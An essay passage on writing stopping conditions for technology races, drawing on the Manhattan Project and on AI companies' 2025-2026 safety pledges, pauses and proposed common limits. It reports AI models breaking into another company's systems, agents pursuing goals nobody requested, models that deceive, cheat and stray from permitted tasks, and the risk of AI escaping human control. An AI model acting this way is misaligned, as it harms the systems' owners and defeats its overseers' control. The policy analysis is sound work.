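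A new purpose can also replace the old one without anybody deciding that it should. Over dinner in March 1944, Rotblat heard General Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Many scientists who had wanted a bomb to deter Hitler gradually came to want one to use against Japan. Either purpose might have justified the project, but they required different decisions about how many bombs to build, whom to tell and whether a demonstration would be enough. A project that loses its original purpose should need new approval for the new one, based on the remaining cost and risk.

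Scientists who resign put their own careers at risk, while the project usually carries on without much delay. Rotblat's departure did not stop work on the bomb, and he had to face a security file containing false accusations that he planned to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Scientists who each think the project should stop may therefore all stay, unless they have some way to act together.

Deciding in advance when to change course seems to help. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways to reduce escalation and found that people put less money into a failing choice if they had first set a minimum result it had to reach. Telling people that others would judge how they made the decision, rather than how it turned out, also helped. These were again short exercises, without a war or a rival, but they support writing a stopping condition before anyone is desperate to finish.

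### Writing a stopping condition

A useful stopping condition specifies the belief it tests, the observation that triggers it, who decides, and what happens next. "We will stop if the risks become unacceptable" specifies none of these clearly, so people who want to continue can always decide that the risks are still acceptable.

The laboratory director, who believes a rival will finish in month 20, could write the following:

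| Part | The laboratory's condition |
|---|---|
| Belief | The rival is running a crash programme that could finish by about month 20. |
| Observation | By the end of month 6, outside analysts have found fewer than two of three signs: a new site with a large power supply, bulk orders for a key material, and leading scientists who have stopped publishing. |
| Who decides | Three reviewers whose funding doesn't depend on the project. The project slows down unless they vote, in writing, to continue at full speed. |
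| What happens next | Within 30 days, overtime ends, early production stops, and the full four-month test becomes compulsory. If two signs appear later, the reviewers meet again within a week. |

The observation has to be much more likely if the belief is false than if it is true. Suppose the director is 70% sure that the rival is racing. If it is, there is a 10% chance that the analysts will find fewer than two signs, and if it isn't, there is an 80% chance. Finding fewer than two then lowers the director's confidence from 70% to 23%. But if the analysts search so poorly that they would miss a real programme 60% of the time, the same result lowers it only to 64%. For a long time, the Allies' search for a German bomb had this weakness.

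Even the good search would wrongly slow the laboratory in one out of ten real races, so the condition includes a way to speed up again. If a slowdown is easy to reverse, its trigger can also be more sensitive, because a false alarm delays the laboratory by only a few weeks.

Slower work should be the default because a divided or distracted committee often does nothing. If the project continues until somebody votes to stop it, inaction keeps it in the race. The director should also have to give reasons and wait, say, 60 days before changing the condition. Otherwise the director could easily rewrite it just as it takes effect.

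The laboratory needs a separate condition for the technology, because it could be right about the rival and still be about to launch something dangerous. If the four-month test finds the fault, the launch should wait until a repair has passed the same test. This condition doesn't depend on what the rival does. The main dispute about the promises AI companies have made is whether such conditions should.

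### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The best-known stopping condition in AI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, the wording of which was unchanged as of June 2026. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but gives the example of a project with more than a 50% chance of succeeding within two years.

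The promise specifies what OpenAI would do and includes a numerical trigger, which is more than most such promises offer. But it doesn't specify who estimates the chance of success or who judges whether the other project is careful enough. According to forecasts from November 2026, some company may well have an even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could still claim that it is just as close, or that no rival is safe enough to deserve its help, and the charter gives nobody else the power to overrule it.

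The promise has also become less prominent. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. OpenAI instead says it expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That may be more realistic for a company of its size, but it is a much weaker commitment.

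### Clauses about less careful rivals

Some companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 safety framework update that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

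Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still relied on the April 2025 version. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The people with the final say would therefore also have to explain a delay to investors.

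Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that if a rival were already creating a serious danger, the extra risk from Anthropic's own system would be small. The policy also committed the company to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It argued that a company that paused alone would leave "the developers with the weakest protections" to set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July puts its commitments about competitors in a separate appendix.

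There is a good argument for clauses like these when the danger is people misusing AI. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model without safeguards. If a rival has already released one, strict safeguards on a second model may inconvenience honest users while protecting almost nobody.

The argument fails if each system is dangerous by itself. Suppose a rival's poorly tested AI has a 10% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster. A second system with the same independent risk raises the total from 10% to 19%, so it adds almost as much danger as the first. A clause about rivals should therefore apply only to the kinds of harm that the rival has already made easy. OpenAI's third condition could limit the clause in this way, but only if the company's assessment of overall risk separates those harms from the dangers that each new system adds.

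Clauses like these can also spread a race from one company to others. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has dropped its safeguards. If a company that makes this mistake weakens its own safeguards, and all the others then relax theirs, there is a 41% chance that all five will weaken their safeguards within a year, even though none set out to be careless. Requiring each company to stay slightly more protective than its worst rival doesn't prevent this, because all five can still end up just above a very low standard.

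OpenAI's promises to confirm the facts and announce the change make such a mistake less likely. Having an outsider confirm the facts would be safer still, as would restoring the old safeguards automatically after a few months unless the company can show that the rival is still a danger.

Removing a promise has its own drawbacks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. According to Semafor, a board member defended the change as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he would stay bound when the Sirens made him want to get free. Even if Anthropic's old promise was unwise for a company acting alone, its removal is evidence that companies' promises may not survive strong competition.

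### The turn to pacing in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, asks the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to limit the speed of automated AI research. It doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. It has the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic's chief executive also signed it, five months after the company dropped its promise to pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no single actor was willing to stop alone.

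On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons are that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal together in ways nobody had asked for. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet.

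He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
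- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him within a day. OpenAI also ruled out going public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to Curry (2026) in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that OpenAI's head of global policy said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google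 for several weeks.

Critics in the United States and China suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competition. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who think the leading companies want to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers. The Chinese state-owned newspaper also points out that the essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company had not slowed its own work. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

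The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of the proposal better than others. A large company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a small one, so compulsory testing could protect the leaders. A limit on how fast the best models improve would instead restrain the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. The Chinese complaint is harder to answer, because Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, and China has little reason to accept a speed limit from a rival that intends to stay ahead.

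### What companies have done since

OpenAI has slowed down more visibly than any other company. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

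This is good evidence that a company in a close race can act on a bad test result. It is weaker evidence that companies will accept long delays, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September and released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit speed. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and that minimum standards for their internal controls would follow by the end of January.

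Gan doesn't expect the accord to slow the race, since each company still gains as much from getting ahead. But the accord could make the race somewhat safer. In Gan's model, making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even if they keep racing. The accord doesn't require anything close to 25%, so this reduction is closer to an upper limit on what audits might achieve than to a forecast.

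Agreements between companies have been more difficult. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that a deal for the two companies to test each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Companies that agree to hold back their products may also be breaking competition law. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a legal waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one.

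### A common limit

The most specific proposal came on 22 November from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested that developers agree on a first limit, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and not cross it until people had better ways to monitor AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a lower score is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes at 0.68 to 0.70. At these three values, a model gives the correct next fragment roughly a 37%, 47% and 50% chance, respectively.

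Perplexity has the advantage that developers can measure it before a model has finished training, but companies can't yet compare their scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more fragments than OpenAI's do. Suppose one model treats a word as one fragment and gives it a 25% chance, while another splits it into two fragments and gives each a 50% chance. Both models predict the word equally well, but the second model's logarithmic score per fragment is half as high.

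Companies could fix this by measuring prediction per character on the same secret text, which an outside evaluator could keep. That would not answer a second objection from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who replied on 4 December that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, as equals because they have almost the same score of 0.904, but they rate 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

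Pachocki did propose other measurements too, so Kaplan's objection is a reason to add them, not to abandon the idea. The larger gap is that nobody has said who would decide whether a company had reached the limit or met the conditions for crossing it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman also call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but The Rupture Brief notes that they name no outside verifier. Kaplan does ask for evaluators inside the companies, so the two proposals would work better together.

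The table compares the main commitments and proposals:

| Step | Whom it binds | Does it limit speed? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project | OpenAI | Yes, once triggered | Partly, but OpenAI judges the trigger |
| OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, while it chooses | Yes, for a time | The missing release, but not the paused training |
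| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | No | Yes, if the evaluators can publish what they find |
| July statement | Nobody | No | There is nothing to verify |
| White House Accord | Six companies, without penalties | No | Partly, through auditors |
| Pachocki's common limit | Nobody yet; every company that joins | Yes | Not until companies share a measure |

No step yet limits the speed of several companies in a way that outsiders can check. The embedded evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they may still be the most useful step so far because they could help a company prove that it has slowed. The models of trust and detection suggest that such proof gives rivals a reason to follow, without having to take the company's word. The evaluators' usefulness will depend on whether they can report what they see without the company's permission.

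### The less careful rival

The strongest reason not to slow down is that a less careful rival may take the lead. It is sometimes a good reason. Suppose a company that keeps going has a 60% chance of winning with technology that is 80% safe. A short pause would change these figures to 50% and 90%, and a long one to 40% and 95%. With an enmity of 0.2, and counting a safe win as 1 and a disaster as 0, the choices are worth:

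| Choice | Rival 30% safe | Rival 50% safe | Rival 70% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.704 |
| Short pause | 0.570 | 0.650 | 0.730 |
| Long pause | 0.524 | 0.620 | 0.716 |

The company should keep going if its rival is very careless. A short pause is best against the other two rivals, and even the long pause is better than carrying on if the rival is 70% safe. A company with an enmity of 1 should keep going in all three cases, so someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as disaster can reasonably reject both pauses on these numbers.

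Anyone who raises the objection therefore needs evidence about the rival's safety, which companies are poor judges of. Each can see its own precautions but not its rival's, so each may sincerely believe that the other is more careless, though they can't both be right. An evaluator who works inside both companies could settle the question, which is another reason to start with Amodei's first step.

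A pause may also shorten a lead by less than its own length. If half of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader, a leader that releases nothing new for four months may lose only about two months of its lead. It is likely to lose more if the follower does its own research or steals unreleased models. Even if all the American companies slowed down together, Chinese companies could still catch up, and a pause longer than the American lead would put them ahead.

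A leader can make the length of its pause depend on its lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead and wants four months for safety work. It could pause on the condition that an outside evaluator checks the gap every month, and resume early if the lead falls below two months. A company that is only a few weeks ahead would likely lose its lead if it paused that long alone, so it has the most to gain from a limit that also binds its rivals.
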